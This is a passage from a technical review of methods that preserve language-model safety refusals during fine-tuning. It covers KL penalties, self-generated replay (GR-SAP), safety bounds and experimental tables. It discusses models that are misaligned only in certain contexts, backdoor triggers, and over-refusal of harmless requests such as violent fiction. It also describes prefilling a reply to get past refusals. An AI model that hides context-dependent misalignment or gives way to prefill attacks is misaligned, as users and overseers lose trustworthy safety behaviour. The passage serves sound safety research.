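Azarbal and colleagues made the most direct comparison between distribution matching and extra data, using about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. They trained Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice. Mixing the examples into the training data slightly worsened general alignment, and giving them more weight improved alignment but reduced task performance. A KL penalty on the same examples gave a better balance between alignment and task performance, as did DPO, a method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers.

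A reader objected that if the reference model had written the answers, the KL penalty should behave like extra copies of the data. Azarbal and colleagues replied that the reference model hadn't written them. They think cross-entropy taught the model the patterns of that particular dataset, while the KL penalty kept it close to its original behaviour on the same text. Some of the answers were also not very aligned, only better than the rejected alternatives. Mixing in a more varied safety dataset worked better, so the failure was partly due to data quality.

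Extra data can also improve a model beyond its reference, which matching can't do. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) describes attempts to preserve a model's earlier knowledge while training it on mathematics by reinforcement learning. Continued training on the earlier kind of data brought the loss on held-out text below that of the base model without a large drop in mathematical performance. A KL penalty towards the base model did not reproduce the full benefit. This limitation of matching doesn't matter to a provider that is satisfied with its reference model. A provider that wants to correct the model's character during fine-tuning would need new answers, and the model might copy their style as well.

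## Can the model generate its own anchor prompts?

The obvious anchors for protecting refusals are the data used to train the reference model to refuse, but developers rarely release them. Of the four models that Fang and colleagues tested, only OLMo 2 has a public training corpus. A provider can instead use a public safety dataset or generative replay, in which the reference model writes both the prompts and the answers. Language models can produce text that resembles their training data, so the reference model's samples may be closer to the missing alignment data than any public dataset.

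### How GR-SAP builds its data

The procedure runs once for each reference model:

1. **Writing queries.** The provider names one of 38 harm-related topics, such as theft or privacy violation, and asks the model to repeat a request on that topic that it supposedly refused. The provider also supplies the first words of the reply, so the model carries on by writing out a request. It samples 512 candidates per topic, or 19,456 in all.
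2. **Answering them.** The reference model answers each query as if a user had sent it.
3. **Filtering the queries.** A small language model computes each query's perplexity, and the provider drops the lowest and highest 5%, which tend to be trivial or garbled. It then removes near-duplicates and queries with little connection to their topic.
4. **Revising unsafe answers.** WildGuard, a guard model, flags the unsafe answers. The reference model then sees each flagged query again, with a note that the request is harmful and an instruction to refuse, and its refusal replaces the earlier answer.
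5. **Mixing.** Synthetic examples make up a share r of the training data, 10% by default. Fewer than 10% of the model's answers are usually unsafe, but Fang and colleagues oversample the revised ones until they make up half of the synthetic share, if there are enough of them.

A GSM8K run of 7,168 examples therefore contains about 717 synthetic ones, up to half of them revised refusals.

GR-SAP trains with cross-entropy, which for on-policy responses is equivalent to forward KL, here with a λ of about 0.11. However, its responses don't exactly follow the reference model's normal distribution. The revised answers come from a different prompt, and Fang and colleagues sample the others at a temperature of 0.8, which favours likely tokens, and with a cutoff that drops the least likely ones. In the three-token example from the first section, these settings would change the probabilities of "Sorry",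 "The" and "Sure" from 0.89, 0.10 and 0.01 to 0.94, 0.06 and 0. Even the unrevised answers therefore push a model that usually refuses slightly further towards refusal.

### How close are the synthetic data to the original?

Write D for the distribution of prompts in the original alignment data and μ for the distribution of their answers. Write D′ for the distribution of synthetic prompts and p, as before, for the reference model. Fang and colleagues split the divergence between the two datasets into two parts:

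KL(original‖synthetic) = KL(D‖D′) + E[KL(μ(·|x)‖p(·|x))]

The expectation is over the original prompts x. KL(D‖D′) is the query shift. The other term, the alignment residual, measures how far the reference model's answers are from those in its alignment data. The equation is the chain rule for KL and holds for any pair of datasets, provided the synthetic answers come from p. The synthetic data are a good substitute only if both terms are small.

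Fang and colleagues measured the query shift with MAUVE rather than as a divergence. MAUVE compares two collections of text by their embeddings (vectors representing meaning) and gives a score from 0 to 1. The reference collection was OLMo 2's original safety data. The table also shows OLMo 2's harmful-response rate when a tenth of its fine-tuning data came from each source.

| Source | Similarity of queries | Similarity of answers | Harmful-response rate, OLMo 2 |
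|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis | 0.316 | 0.219 | 2.53% |
| BeaverTails | 0.309 | 0.265 | 14.01% |
| SafeRLHF | 0.252 | 0.249 | Not tested |
| GR-SAP | 0.455 | 0.646 | 0.50% |

The self-generated data are clearly the most similar, but 0.455 is far from 1, and no MAUVE score bounds the KL. If 1% of the original prompts were of a kind that the filters always remove, the query shift would be infinite even if the other 99% matched perfectly. Such gaps are plausible because OLMo 2's original data include WildJailbreak, a collection of adversarial prompts, while GR-SAP requests queries by topic. The scores were also computed on the synthetic data before filtering and revision, not on the data used for training.

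MAUVE didn't predict safety among the public datasets either. BeaverTails answers resemble the original ones slightly more than Aegis answers do, but they left OLMo 2 more than five times as harmful as Aegis answers did.

Fang and colleagues assume that the alignment residual is negligible, because language models are powerful and because instruction tuning minimizes the same quantity. The second reason suits their OLMo 2 model, which had been through only supervised fine-tuning. It is weaker for models such as Llama 3, whose training also included methods that don't teach them to reproduce fixed answers. They could have checked the assumption for OLMo 2 by measuring the model's average loss on the original answers. That loss equals the residual plus the entropy of the answers, so it is an upper bound on the residual.

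### What the safety bound guarantees

The theoretical case for mixing in synthetic data rests on a theorem that Fang and colleagues take from Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*. The theorem limits the safety gap G, which is the KL from the original answers to the fine-tuned model's answers, averaged over the original prompts. It is a measure of loss and not a harmful-response rate. With the constants from the proof filled in, the bound for self-generated data is

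G ≤ 2C/λ + 4C·TV(D, D′) + 4C·E[TV(μ, p)] + E[KL(μ‖p)]

Here C is the maximum absolute value of any answer's log-probability. TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. The bound shrinks as λ grows and as the synthetic data get closer to the original data.

At the mixing ratio used in the experiments, though, the theorem guarantees nothing. With r = 0.1, λ is 1/9 and the term 2C/λ equals 18C, but G can't exceed C anyway because no answer can have a loss above C. The term falls below C only when λ is greater than 2, which would require more than two thirds of the training data to be synthetic. The theorem also assumes that the model can represent all the target distributions and that training finds the exact minimum.

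One step of the proof gives a more useful limit. Suppose the synthetic answers are unrevised samples from the reference model, so the penalty is zero at the start. If a run ends with a lower total loss than it started with, the KL on the synthetic prompts can't be more than the fall in task loss divided by λ. At r = 0.1 the limit is nine times that fall, so a fall of 0.3 would allow an average KL of 2.7. Making "Sure" thirty times as likely in the three-token example produced a KL of only 0.32, so even this limit is too loose to rule out a serious loss of refusals at such a small λ.

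Chen, Shen and colleagues also bound the loss in task performance. The bound is λ times a sum over the prompts that appear in both the safety data and the customer's data, so it is zero if the two sets share no prompts. This agrees with the earlier argument that separate anchors interfere less with the task.

### Self-generated data against public datasets

Fang and colleagues fine-tuned four models on five harmless tasks: GSM8K, MATH, sentence completion, pronoun resolution and medical questions. They repeated each run three times and tested the models on harmful requests from BeaverTails, SafeRLHF, WildGuard and WildJailbreak. The table gives harmful-response rates averaged over tasks and test sets. They separately tested the models before fine-tuning, using the same four sets and the same judge.

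| Data mixed in at 10% | OLMo 2 | Llama 3 | Qwen2.5 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.60% | 3.73% | 12.39% | 37.25% |
| None | 0.95% | 6.28% | 16.41% | 45.54% |
| Aegis | 2.53% | 3.62% | 11.78% | 12.81% |
| BeaverTails | 14.01% | 31.60% | 42.21% | 43.42% |
| Original alignment data | 0.60% | Unavailable | Unavailable | Unavailable |
| GR-SAP | 0.50% | 0.58% | 10.70% | 13.68% |

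GR-SAP was the only source that lowered the rate on every model compared with ordinary fine-tuning. Its advantage over Aegis is large on Llama 3 and OLMo 2 but not on the other two models. Aegis did 0.9 points better on Mistral, but its results varied by about 3 points between runs, so the difference means little. The comparison with the original data on OLMo 2 is also close to a tie, at 0.50% and 0.60%, with standard deviations of 0.04 and 0.10 points. OLMo 2 is a poor test of protection because ordinary fine-tuning raised its rate by only about a third of a point.

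On the first three models, accuracy fell by at most 1.8 points on any task. Mistral was less stable. Its accuracy fell from 82.4% to 73.1% on pronoun resolution, with a standard deviation of 8.5 points, and by 4.2 points on medical questions.

### Why did BeaverTails make the models less safe?

Mixing in BeaverTails raised Llama 3's harmful-response rate to five times that of ordinary fine-tuning. The dataset contains many harmful answers, but according to the appendix, Fang and colleagues removed every example with an empty answer or an "unsafe" label from both BeaverTails and Aegis, so the increase did not come from training on answers labeled unsafe.

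What remains depends on what "safe" means. In *BeaverTails* (2023), annotators labeled more than 330,000 question-answer pairs by whether each pair as a whole neutralizes the risk. *CourtGuard* (2026) explains that a pair with a harmful question counts as safe if the answer refuses or offers a harmless alternative. A direct answer to an alarming question can also be safe if it adds no danger. Annotators agreed on the label only 81.68% of the time, so some harmful answers were probably labeled safe.

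*Aegis2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) points out that the answers themselves came from Alpaca-7B. Alpaca-7B learned from the Alpaca instructions, which Guo and colleagues used to destroy a model's refusals. A model trained on Alpaca-7B's answers could pick up the same habit of answering straight away and extend it to sensitive subjects.

Aegis has a different mixture of answers. Ghosh and colleagues generated answers with Mistral-7B-v0.1, which complied with many harmful requests, then had Gemma-2-27B write answers that refuse or redirect the user. Those make up 5,200 of the dataset's 17,368 question-answer pairs. Removing the unsafe pairs would raise the share of refusals further, which probably explains why Aegis lowered the rate on three of the four models. Other public datasets also vary in their mixture. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) finds that the 2,483 supposedly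 safe pairs in the Safety-Tuned Llamas dataset mix refusals with safe completions.

The evidence therefore points to the answers, but Fang et al. never tested the prompts and answers separately. Yi et al. and Lu et al. took their anchor prompts from BeaverTails, used the reference model itself as the target, and kept harmful-response rates at a few percent. Chen, Shen et al. varied only the answers, but with ordinary instructions instead of safety data. They trained a model on Orca, which has answers by GPT-4, then used one of two versions of Alpaca with identical prompts to preserve what it had learned. At every positive λ, the version with GPT-4 answers preserved it better than the version with answers by an older OpenAI model.

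*Safety for Whom?* (2026) likewise treats the source of the answers and the regularization as separate choices. The missing experiment would keep the BeaverTails prompts, replace the answers with samples from the reference model, and repeat the fine-tuning. If the rate fell to GR-SAP's level, a provider wouldn't need the model to write its own prompts.

### Replaying the model's answers or correcting them

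GR-SAP both preserves and corrects the reference model's behaviour, and the ablation in Fang and colleagues' paper shows which effect lowers the harmful-response rate.

| Synthetic data | OLMo 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95% | 6.28% |
| Raw queries and answers | 0.55% | 5.91% |
| After the three query filters | 0.57% | 5.99% |
| Filters, unsafe answers removed | 0.55% | 4.99% |
| Filters, unsafe answers revised | 0.50% | 0.58% |

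On OLMo 2, replaying the raw data brought the rate back to its starting level. On Llama 3, it reversed only 0.4 points of the 2.6-point increase from fine-tuning, which is within the variation between runs. Removing the unsafe answers reversed about half of the increase. Only revision brought the rate below its starting level of 3.73%, so on Llama 3 almost all of the benefit of GR-SAP comes from teaching the model new refusals.

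*ThinkSafe* offers a theory of why removing answers helps so little. In it, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) consider a prompt on which a guard model accepts the reference model's answer with probability α. For any target distribution t that contains only accepted answers,

KL(t‖p) = −ln α + KL(t‖p⁺)

where p⁺ is the reference model's distribution restricted to accepted answers. The smallest possible departure from the reference model is therefore −ln α, and simply discarding rejected answers achieves it. At α = 0.9 this is only 0.11, but at α = 0.1 it is 2.30, and nine out of ten samples are useless.

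GR-SAP samples one answer per query, so removal discards a query with probability 1 − α. Lee and colleagues tested a stricter filter that samples five answers and keeps the prompt only if all five are safe. It keeps 95% of the prompts that the model answers safely 99% of the time, but only 3% of those that it answers safely half the time.

Lee and colleagues avoid this loss by adding an instruction to refuse before each harmful prompt, much as GR-SAP does in its revisions. They aimed to repair the safety of reasoning models, with no customer task involved, and took the prompts from an existing dataset. The table gives results for Qwen3-8B. The safety average combines harmful-response rates on three benchmarks with the refusal rate on XSTest, a set of safe questions that sound dangerous.

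| Training data | Safety average (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| None | 19.6% |
| Own answers, five-sample filter | 21.3% |
| Own answers, steered to refuse | 4.5% |

The instruction changes the relative probabilities of the acceptable answers, so the steered target is further from the reference model than p⁺ is. Lee and colleagues derive a limit on this extra distance but do not measure it directly. They do show that the steered text is familiar to the model: on Qwen3-1.7B, its perplexity was 1.55, compared with 7.35 for safety data from a larger model. Training on another model's answers can reduce reasoning accuracy even when the two models are about the same size. Qwen3-1.7B lost 22.6 points when it trained on steered answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model.

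### What revision costs

Every revised answer is a refusal, whatever the query. One of Fang and colleagues' example queries asks for a vivid murder scene for a crime novel. They treat Llama 3's compliance as a safety failure, but many people would consider the request reasonable. If the guard model flags such answers, oversampling the revisions teaches the model to refuse to write violent fiction. Fang and colleagues did not measure over-refusal, so it could partly explain their 0.58% result.

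The wording of the refusals probably matters. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compares safety training on refusal statements with training on rationales, which explain why a request is a problem. With 256 to 2,048 safety examples, training on rationales alone gave fewer false refusals than training on refusal statements or on both together. GR-SAP's instruction requires only a refusal, not a reason.

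Lee and colleagues report a more encouraging result. Their steered answers include the model's reasoning about the request, and the training mixture contains the model's own answers to harmless prompts. On Qwen3-8B, refusals of harmless XSTest prompts rose from 0.4% to 1.2%, while harmful answers on HarmBench fell from 35.1% to 9.1%. DirectRefusal, which trains on refusals after a fixed, minimal line of thought, left the model refusing 37.6% of the harmless XSTest prompts. The two methods differ in several ways, but the result shows that a model can train on its own refusals without becoming much more cautious.

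Lee and colleagues also tested a version that keeps cross-entropy for the steered refusals but uses forward KL over the full vocabulary on the harmless prompts. On Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model, this lowered the safety average from 29.7% to 26.4% and raised reasoning accuracy from 44.0% to 45.5%. The result suggests that a provider could train on new answers where the reference model is unsafe and match its distribution everywhere else, though the evidence is one comparison on one model.

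The choice of guard model affects both the data and the measured results. GR-SAP uses WildGuard both to select answers for revision and to judge the fine-tuned models, so the revisions fix the same kinds of errors that the evaluation counts. Lee and colleagues also used a single guard model, Llama-Guard-3, in both roles. Fang and colleagues compared WildGuard with Llama-Guard-3-8B on the models before fine-tuning and found similar trends overall, but WildGuard flagged 31.4% of Mistral's answers to BeaverTails requests, while Llama-Guard-3-8B flagged 8.9%.

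More synthetic data did not always help. When Fang and colleagues raised r from 0.1 to 0.3 while training Llama 3 on GSM8K, the model's harmful-response rate on WildJailbreak rose from 0.86% to 8.07%. The bound on the safety gap implies the opposite trend, since its λ term shrinks as r grows. Fang and colleagues suggest that the extra data introduce noise that weakens the model's safety boundaries. A shortage of revised answers could also be the cause. A GSM8K run at r = 0.3 would need about 1,075, and fewer may remain after filtering, in which case ordinary answers would make up a larger share of the synthetic data.

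### Replay without safety prompts

Marek and colleagues removed the topic prompts and gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct only the marker that opens a document. The model wrote text like its pretraining data, including the title of a medical trial, a history of Cinderella and some Python code. In the Verilog experiment, a KL penalty on this text was about as effective at preventing forgetting as the same penalty on a public pretraining corpus.

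Llama's pretraining data aren't public, so Marek and colleagues also trained a 205-million-parameter model from scratch and then fine-tuned it on mathematical text. KL on the real pretraining data and KL on self-generated samples both led to less forgetting than ordinary fine-tuning or a LoRA adapter. Cross-entropy on replay data did almost as well.

These experiments measured general knowledge and the loss on pretraining text, but not safety. Refusals respond to a user's request, so samples without one may constrain refusals no better than ordinary instructions do, and perhaps less well, since the samples aren't in the form of a conversation. The experiments therefore show that a model can generate the text needed to preserve its general knowledge, but not whether the same text would preserve refusals.

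The replay weight λ may matter more for safety replay than Fang and colleagues' results suggest. Marek and colleagues used λ = 10 in the 205-million-parameter experiment, which corresponds to a mixture with 91% replay data. Fang and colleagues went no higher than λ = 0.43 (r = 0.3) and tested raw replay only at λ = 0.11. Raw replay might have protected Llama 3 much better at a higher weight.

Even a perfect anchor set can't prevent forgetting if the model has no spare capacity. Marek and colleagues trained a model of 6 million parameters on 17,000 tokens of text per parameter. It could learn Spanish only by getting worse at English, while a model trained on 20 tokens per parameter could learn it without that loss. Some small commercial models are also trained on tens of thousands of tokens per parameter, so matching may reduce their task performance more than it does for larger models.

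### Requests the model won't write

Safety-trained models tend to refuse when asked to write harmful instructions, as *HarmAug* (2024) notes. GR-SAP avoids this by asking the model for an earlier request and writing the start of the model's reply. This probably works because safety training is shallow. A model trained to recover from harmful openings, as in Qi and colleagues' experiment, might therefore stop partway through the query, so better-protected models could be worse at writing their own anchors.

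Some of the queries the models generate are mild. OLMo 2 wrote a request for ways to travel unnoticed from "point A to point B", and Qwen2.5 wrote one for access to a cloud storage system without the official login. The set also contains few harmless questions on sensitive subjects and few elaborately disguised requests, because all 38 topics name a harm and the relevance filter removes queries that stray from them.

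The WildJailbreak results are mixed on how much this narrowness matters. Llama 3's rate on these adversarial prompts rose from 10.5% before fine-tuning to 22.9% after ordinary training on GSM8K. With GR-SAP it fell below 1%, so refusals learned from plain queries carried over to disguised ones.

On Qwen2.5, revision apparently corrected the model on requests like the ones it wrote for itself but left most of its weakness to adversarial prompts in place. Before fine-tuning, the model's rate of harmful responses was 41.5% on WildJailbreak, and its rates on the other three test sets added up to 8.0%. With GR-SAP, the four rates averaged 10.7%, so they added up to 42.8%. Unless the other three got worse, the WildJailbreak rate must still be at least 34.8%.

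## Does matching on the anchors hold for requests outside the set?

With GR-SAP, refusals carried over from plain requests to disguised ones on Llama 3, but apparently not on Qwen2.5. Every anchor method depends on this kind of generalization, because users can phrase requests in far more ways than a training run can include. Mathematical proofs can guarantee some of the protection, but little beyond the anchors themselves. For other requests, protection depends on how well the model generalizes, which only experiments can show.

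### What a small KL guarantees

Take one anchor prompt and the two models' distributions over whole answers to it. Pinsker's inequality limits the total variation distance between them, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to any set of answers:

TV(p, q) ≤ √(KL / 2)

If the KL divergence between the fine-tuned and reference models' answer distributions is 0.02 nats, their total variation distance is at most √(0.02/2) = 0.1, so their chances of complying differ by at most 10 percentage points. This holds for forward and reverse KL, and for any definition of compliance, because the bound covers every set of answers.

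The limit is stricter for requests that the reference model almost always refuses. Sorting the answers into compliant and non-compliant can't increase the KL, so the KL between the two-outcome distributions is also at most 0.02. If the reference model complies 1% of the time, the fine-tuned model can comply at most 4.4% of the time with forward KL and 3.6% with reverse KL. Pinsker's inequality alone would allow 11%.

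The guarantee for a single prompt no longer holds if the provider knows only the average KL. An average of 0.02 over 100 anchors could mean 99 anchors at zero and one at 2.0. At 2.0, Pinsker's inequality puts no limit on the change in compliance, and the stricter calculation for forward KL still lets compliance rise from 1% to 87%. The average does limit the change in mean compliance over the 100 anchors to 10 percentage points. But a user who finds the one bad prompt can send it repeatedly, so a provider should check the largest KL in the set as well as the average.

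Averaging over tokens has the same effect. Training code often reports the average KL per token, but the KL over a whole answer is the sum over its tokens. An average of 0.02 per token adds up to 2.0 over a 100-token answer. To keep the whole answer at 0.02, the average per token would have to be 0.0002.

Forward KL also gives little weight to answers with openings the reference model rarely produces. If the reference model opens with "Sure" once in a thousand answers, a KL of 20 over everything that follows "Sure" adds only 0.02 to the total. But a user who supplies "Sure" as the opening gets answers only from that part of the distribution. A small forward KL on a prompt therefore guarantees almost nothing about the model's behavior on the same prompt with a harmful opening attached.

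### When the requests change

The limits so far concern the anchors. To extend them to other requests, write f(x) for the probability that the fine-tuned model answers request x harmfully. Let A(x) be the share of x among the requests that the provider examined, and B(x) its share among the requests that users send. The two failure rates differ by

rate on B − rate on A = Σ [B(x) − A(x)] · f(x) ≤ TV(A, B)

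Since f(x) lies between 0 and 1, the sum is largest when f is 1 for every request that is more common under B than under A and 0 for every other request. The sum then equals the total variation distance between A and B, so the failure rate on new requests is at most the old rate plus this distance.

A model can reach this limit. Suppose 1% of the provider's test requests concern malware, and the model answers all of those harmfully and refuses the rest, for a failure rate of 1%. If one group of users asks about malware 20% of the time and about the other subjects in the same proportions as before, the distance is 0.19 and the failure rate is 20%, which is exactly the test failure rate plus the distance.

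Both inequalities together give a limit on the fine-tuned model's failure rate for new requests:

rate on B ≤ reference model's rate on A + √(K / 2) + TV(A, B)

where K is the average KL over the requests in A. With a reference rate of 1%, a K of 0.02 and a distance of 0.1, the limit is 21%. GR-SAP's bound contains a similar term for the distance between synthetic and original prompts.

The formula is useless when A is the anchor set itself. Users almost never type the exact text of one of 100 anchors, so the distance is close to 1. The distance between a set of English requests and the same requests in Swahili is also 1. The formula treats "How do I make a bomb?" and "How can I make a bomb?" as unrelated texts. A language model probably responds to both in much the same way, and anchor methods rely on this, but it depends on the model and can't be proved from the anchor set alone.

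### What a clean test shows

A provider can estimate the failure rate on a wider population of requests by testing the model on fresh prompts drawn from that population. If the true rate is r, the chance that 300 independent prompts produce no harmful answer is (1 − r)³⁰⁰, which is 4.9% at r = 1%. A provider that sees no failures in 300 prompts can therefore conclude, with about 95% confidence, that the rate is below 1%. In general, if none of n prompts produces a failure, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/n.

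That conclusion covers only prompts drawn the same way as the 300. If they were all direct questions in English, the rate of harmful answers to role-play prompts could be anything, because the distance between the two kinds of prompt is 1. The limit also assumes a perfect judge, and a judge that misses half of the harmful answers raises it from 1% to 2%. Sampling more answers to the same prompts doesn't help much, because 300 answers to three prompts still cover only three prompts.

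The 300 test prompts can't be the anchors, because the calculation assumes that the model doesn't depend on the test prompts, and training specifically lowers the penalty on the anchors. In the extreme case, a model could memorize its 300 anchors, refuse all of them and comply with everything else. Lu and colleagues found that other harmful requests lie near a single anchor in the model's hidden states, which is a reason to doubt that this happens, but a test on the anchors would give the same result either way. The results of *Learning to Stay Safe* on other benchmarks are therefore better evidence about transfer than its main experiment.

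### Repair from a single example

Some experiments suggest that refusals generalize widely from very little data. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) damaged a model by fine-tuning, then trained it for ten epochs on a refusal to one harmful question, which asked how to bypass system security checks. The repair used ordinary cross-entropy with no KL penalty, so it shows how one safety example generalizes but is only indirect evidence of how an anchor would.

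KL did help choose the example. The researchers collected 256 harmful instructions, mostly from public red-teaming data, and generated refusals with Llama-2-7B-Chat. They then searched for the example that would bring the repaired model closest to both the original model on harmful requests and the fine-tuned model on the customer's task. The 256 instructions did not overlap with the test requests.

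The table gives harmful-response rates before and after the repair. Before any fine-tuning, the rates were 1.5% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 23.6% for Mistral-7B-Instruct and 12.1% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama, damaged | Llama, repaired | Mistral, damaged | Mistral, repaired | Qwen, damaged | Qwen, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 95.5% | 0.0% | 98.5% | 16.4% | 98.8% | 10.0% |
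| Identity shifting | 84.5% | 0.0% | 81.8% | 15.5% | 90.3% | 9.7% |
| Backdoor, with trigger | 92.7% | 0.0% | 82.4% | 18.2% | 92.7% | 10.6% |
| GSM8K | 7.6% | 0.0% | 29.4% | 16.4% | 14.5% | 9.1% |
| SAMSum | 30.9% | 0.0% | 45.2% | 18.5% | 33.9% | 10.3% |

The most striking result is in the backdoor row, where the repair example removed most of the triggered behaviour even though it contained no trigger. Damage from 500 or 1,000 harmful examples was as easy to repair as damage from 100. Scores on the customer's tasks changed by at most a few tenths of a point. Adding more safety examples improved safety only slightly and noticeably reduced task performance.

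Zhang and colleagues also varied the example. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, which raised its harmful-response rate to 95.2%, then repaired it separately with one example from each of eleven harm categories. An example about illegal activity reduced the rate to 0.6%, and one about privacy reduced it to 1.2%. Examples about hate speech and economic harm left it at 12.4%, financial advice at 15.2% and malware at 16.4%. The 330 test requests cover the same eleven categories. If each example had protected only its own category, the rates would have been near 87%, so even the weakest example protected most of the other categories.

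Three examples that the researchers call general did best, with rates of 0.0%, 0.0% and 0.3%. The label doesn't explain much, since one of them is the question about system security checks, which is as specific as the one about malware. Each rate seems to come from one training run, so some of the difference between categories may be noise.

In another comparison, they picked the best example from each of several sources. Rates after the repair were below 1% on both Llama models, 14% to 20% on Mistral and 10% to 12% on Qwen. The best example from Anthropic's HH dataset asks for "something bad", and its answer says only that the question is unclear. It brought both Llama models to 0%. So an answer that isn't a proper refusal can be enough, but they chose each example from 10,000 candidates per dataset, and a random one might do worse.

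They attribute the result to the shape of the gradient. For a single safety example, the 20 largest components of the gradient matrix held 86% to 95% of its total size, and its main directions overlapped strongly with those of the average gradient over all 256 examples. Different refusals would then push the weights in nearly the same direction. Any short text should show some of this concentration, since each token contributes only one component to the gradient of a weight matrix. A comparison with short harmless examples would show how much of it is related to safety.

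The repair is limited evidence about anchors because it doesn't bring back the reference model's distribution, which an anchor penalty aims to preserve. The repaired models became safer than they were before fine-tuning, so the single training example taught new refusals as well as restoring old ones. In one published comparison, the original Llama model answered a question about a pipe bomb by explaining that such devices are illegal and dangerous, while the repaired model apologized and recommended following safety guidelines, in almost the same words as its training example.

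The other limitation is that the evaluation only partly tests for over-refusal. Scores on general-knowledge and chat benchmarks barely changed, so the model didn't start refusing everything. But these benchmarks contain few harmless questions that sound dangerous, which a model trained on one short refusal would be likely to refuse.

*DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) suggests a possible reason for the wide transfer. The paper compares Llama-3-8B-Instruct's internal activations on harmful prompts before and after fine-tuning on harmless data. After fine-tuning, the activations still separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, but the model's general tendency to comply had changed. If fine-tuning mostly produces one broad shift like this, matching on a few harmful anchors from any subject would detect and counter it. The argument fails for changes that depend on context, because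 a model can keep its old behaviour on every anchor and still behave differently elsewhere.

### Behaviour that appears only in some contexts

*Conditional misalignment* gives examples of such changes. In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and harmless chat. They asked eight open-ended questions, each 100 times, in three training runs per mixture. The questions appeared both alone and with a system prompt that told the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string, which made the context look like the insecure-code data.

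| Insecure code in the mixture | GPT-4o, questions alone | GPT-4o, coding-style prompt | GPT-4.1, questions alone | GPT-4.1, coding-style prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Below 0.4% | 22.3% | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | Below 0.4% | 25.0% | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |

When insecure code made up 20% of the fine-tuning data, GPT-4o looked almost perfectly aligned on the standard questions but gave misaligned answers more than a fifth of the time under the coding-style prompt. Even 5% insecure code left some misalignment under that prompt. Raising the share from 20% to 90% increased GPT-4o's misalignment rate under the prompt by less than three percentage points, so diluting the insecure code with harmless chat had little effect over that range.

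This experiment tested data mixing, not a KL penalty. For GPT-4.1, however, the harmless chat answers were on-policy because GPT-4.1 itself generated them. Mixing them in is therefore equivalent on average to a forward KL penalty with the chat prompts as anchors, provided that the answers were sampled from the model's own distribution. At 20% insecure code, the on-policy share r is 0.8, which corresponds to a λ of 4 if the chat answers and the code are about equally long. Even this heavy penalty left 31.2% of the answers misaligned under the coding-style prompt. The equivalence doesn't hold for GPT-4o, because its chat answers came from another model.

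One would expect this result if a penalty acts only in the contexts its anchors cover. The chat anchors contain no coding context, so a model can match the reference on all of them and still learn a different character for coding contexts. A direct test would be to train on insecure code with an explicit KL penalty on chat anchors, then repeat the run with some of the chat questions placed under a coding-style system prompt. If the second run removed the misalignment, the provider would still need to check whether it appeared in a third kind of context.

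The context can also be a topic. In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of fish recipes that contained a poisonous ingredient and normal recipes for other dishes. With 20% poisoned fish recipes, the model gave no misaligned answers to general questions such as how to make money quickly. When the question mentioned the maritime industry, 4.3% of the answers were misaligned, and when it mentioned boredom on a fishing trip, 8.7% were. The model's score on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of truthful answers, matched the original model's. A provider using general-purpose anchors and a general-purpose test would not have detected the problem.

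Training on harmless data after the harmful data worked better than mixing the two. When GPT-4o was trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless chat examples, misaligned answers under the coding-style prompt fell to 0.41%. That was still about ten times the rate without the prompt, and the original model gave none. The conditional behaviour may have been so much stronger in the mixed runs because their training data included insecure code until the end.

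Soligo and colleagues' narrowly misaligned models show a different limitation. The KL penalty protected behavior on general questions, including ones outside the anchor set, but the protection disappeared when training continued without the penalty.

The objective, T + λD, suggests why. At its minimum, ∇T = −λ∇D. If the penalty is keeping the model from the broad solution, neither gradient is zero, so the task loss still pushes towards that solution and starts moving the weights as soon as the penalty is removed. Soligo and colleagues found that the broad solution has the lower training loss, which fits this account. This protection lasts only as long as the provider controls every later training run, including a customer's second round on the same data.

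### Does drift on the training data predict damage elsewhere?

A provider could avoid building a wide test if some easily computed measurement predicted the damage. The KL on the customer's training data is an obvious candidate because training computes the model's probabilities there anyway. Earlier work on a small image classifier found that this KL best predicted forgetting. Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, tested whether this holds for language models.

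They taught several models the contents of new documents and measured what the models forgot. One set of documents, KUP, consists of 5,000 synthetic news stories that contradict what the models already know. The other, BioASQ, is biomedical text. For each combination of model, document set and test, they computed the correlation across six fine-tuned models between the KL per token on the training data and the loss on the test, which was either IFEval, a test of instruction following, or MATH. A positive correlation means that more drift came with more forgetting.

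| Model | Training documents | Correlation with loss on IFEval | Correlation with loss on MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | KUP | +0.22 | +0.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | BioASQ | −0.54 | +0.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | KUP | +0.51 | +0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | BioASQ | −0.55 | −0.40 |

Five of the eight correlations are positive and three are negative. Each is based on six points, so it would have to exceed about 0.81 in absolute value to differ significantly from zero at the 5% level, and none comes close. The 95% interval around +0.54 runs from about −0.5 to +0.9. The data are therefore compatible with a strong relation, no relation or a reversed one. Padmanabhan and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they note the small samples.

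There is good reason to expect a weak relation, because the KL on training documents measures both how much the model has learned from them and how much it has drifted in unwanted ways. Results from Padmanabhan and colleagues' own method, DiSC, suggest that the two are partly separable. DiSC trains the model to predict each sentence without the preceding text, using as its target the frozen original model's predictions with that text. Among versions of Qwen2.5-7B that had lost no more than about five points on instruction following, mathematics and code, DiSC learned more than ordinary fine-tuning, scoring 44.2% on questions about the news stories compared with 36.3%. It also scored a point higher on instruction following, but a point lower on mathematics and more than five points lower on code.

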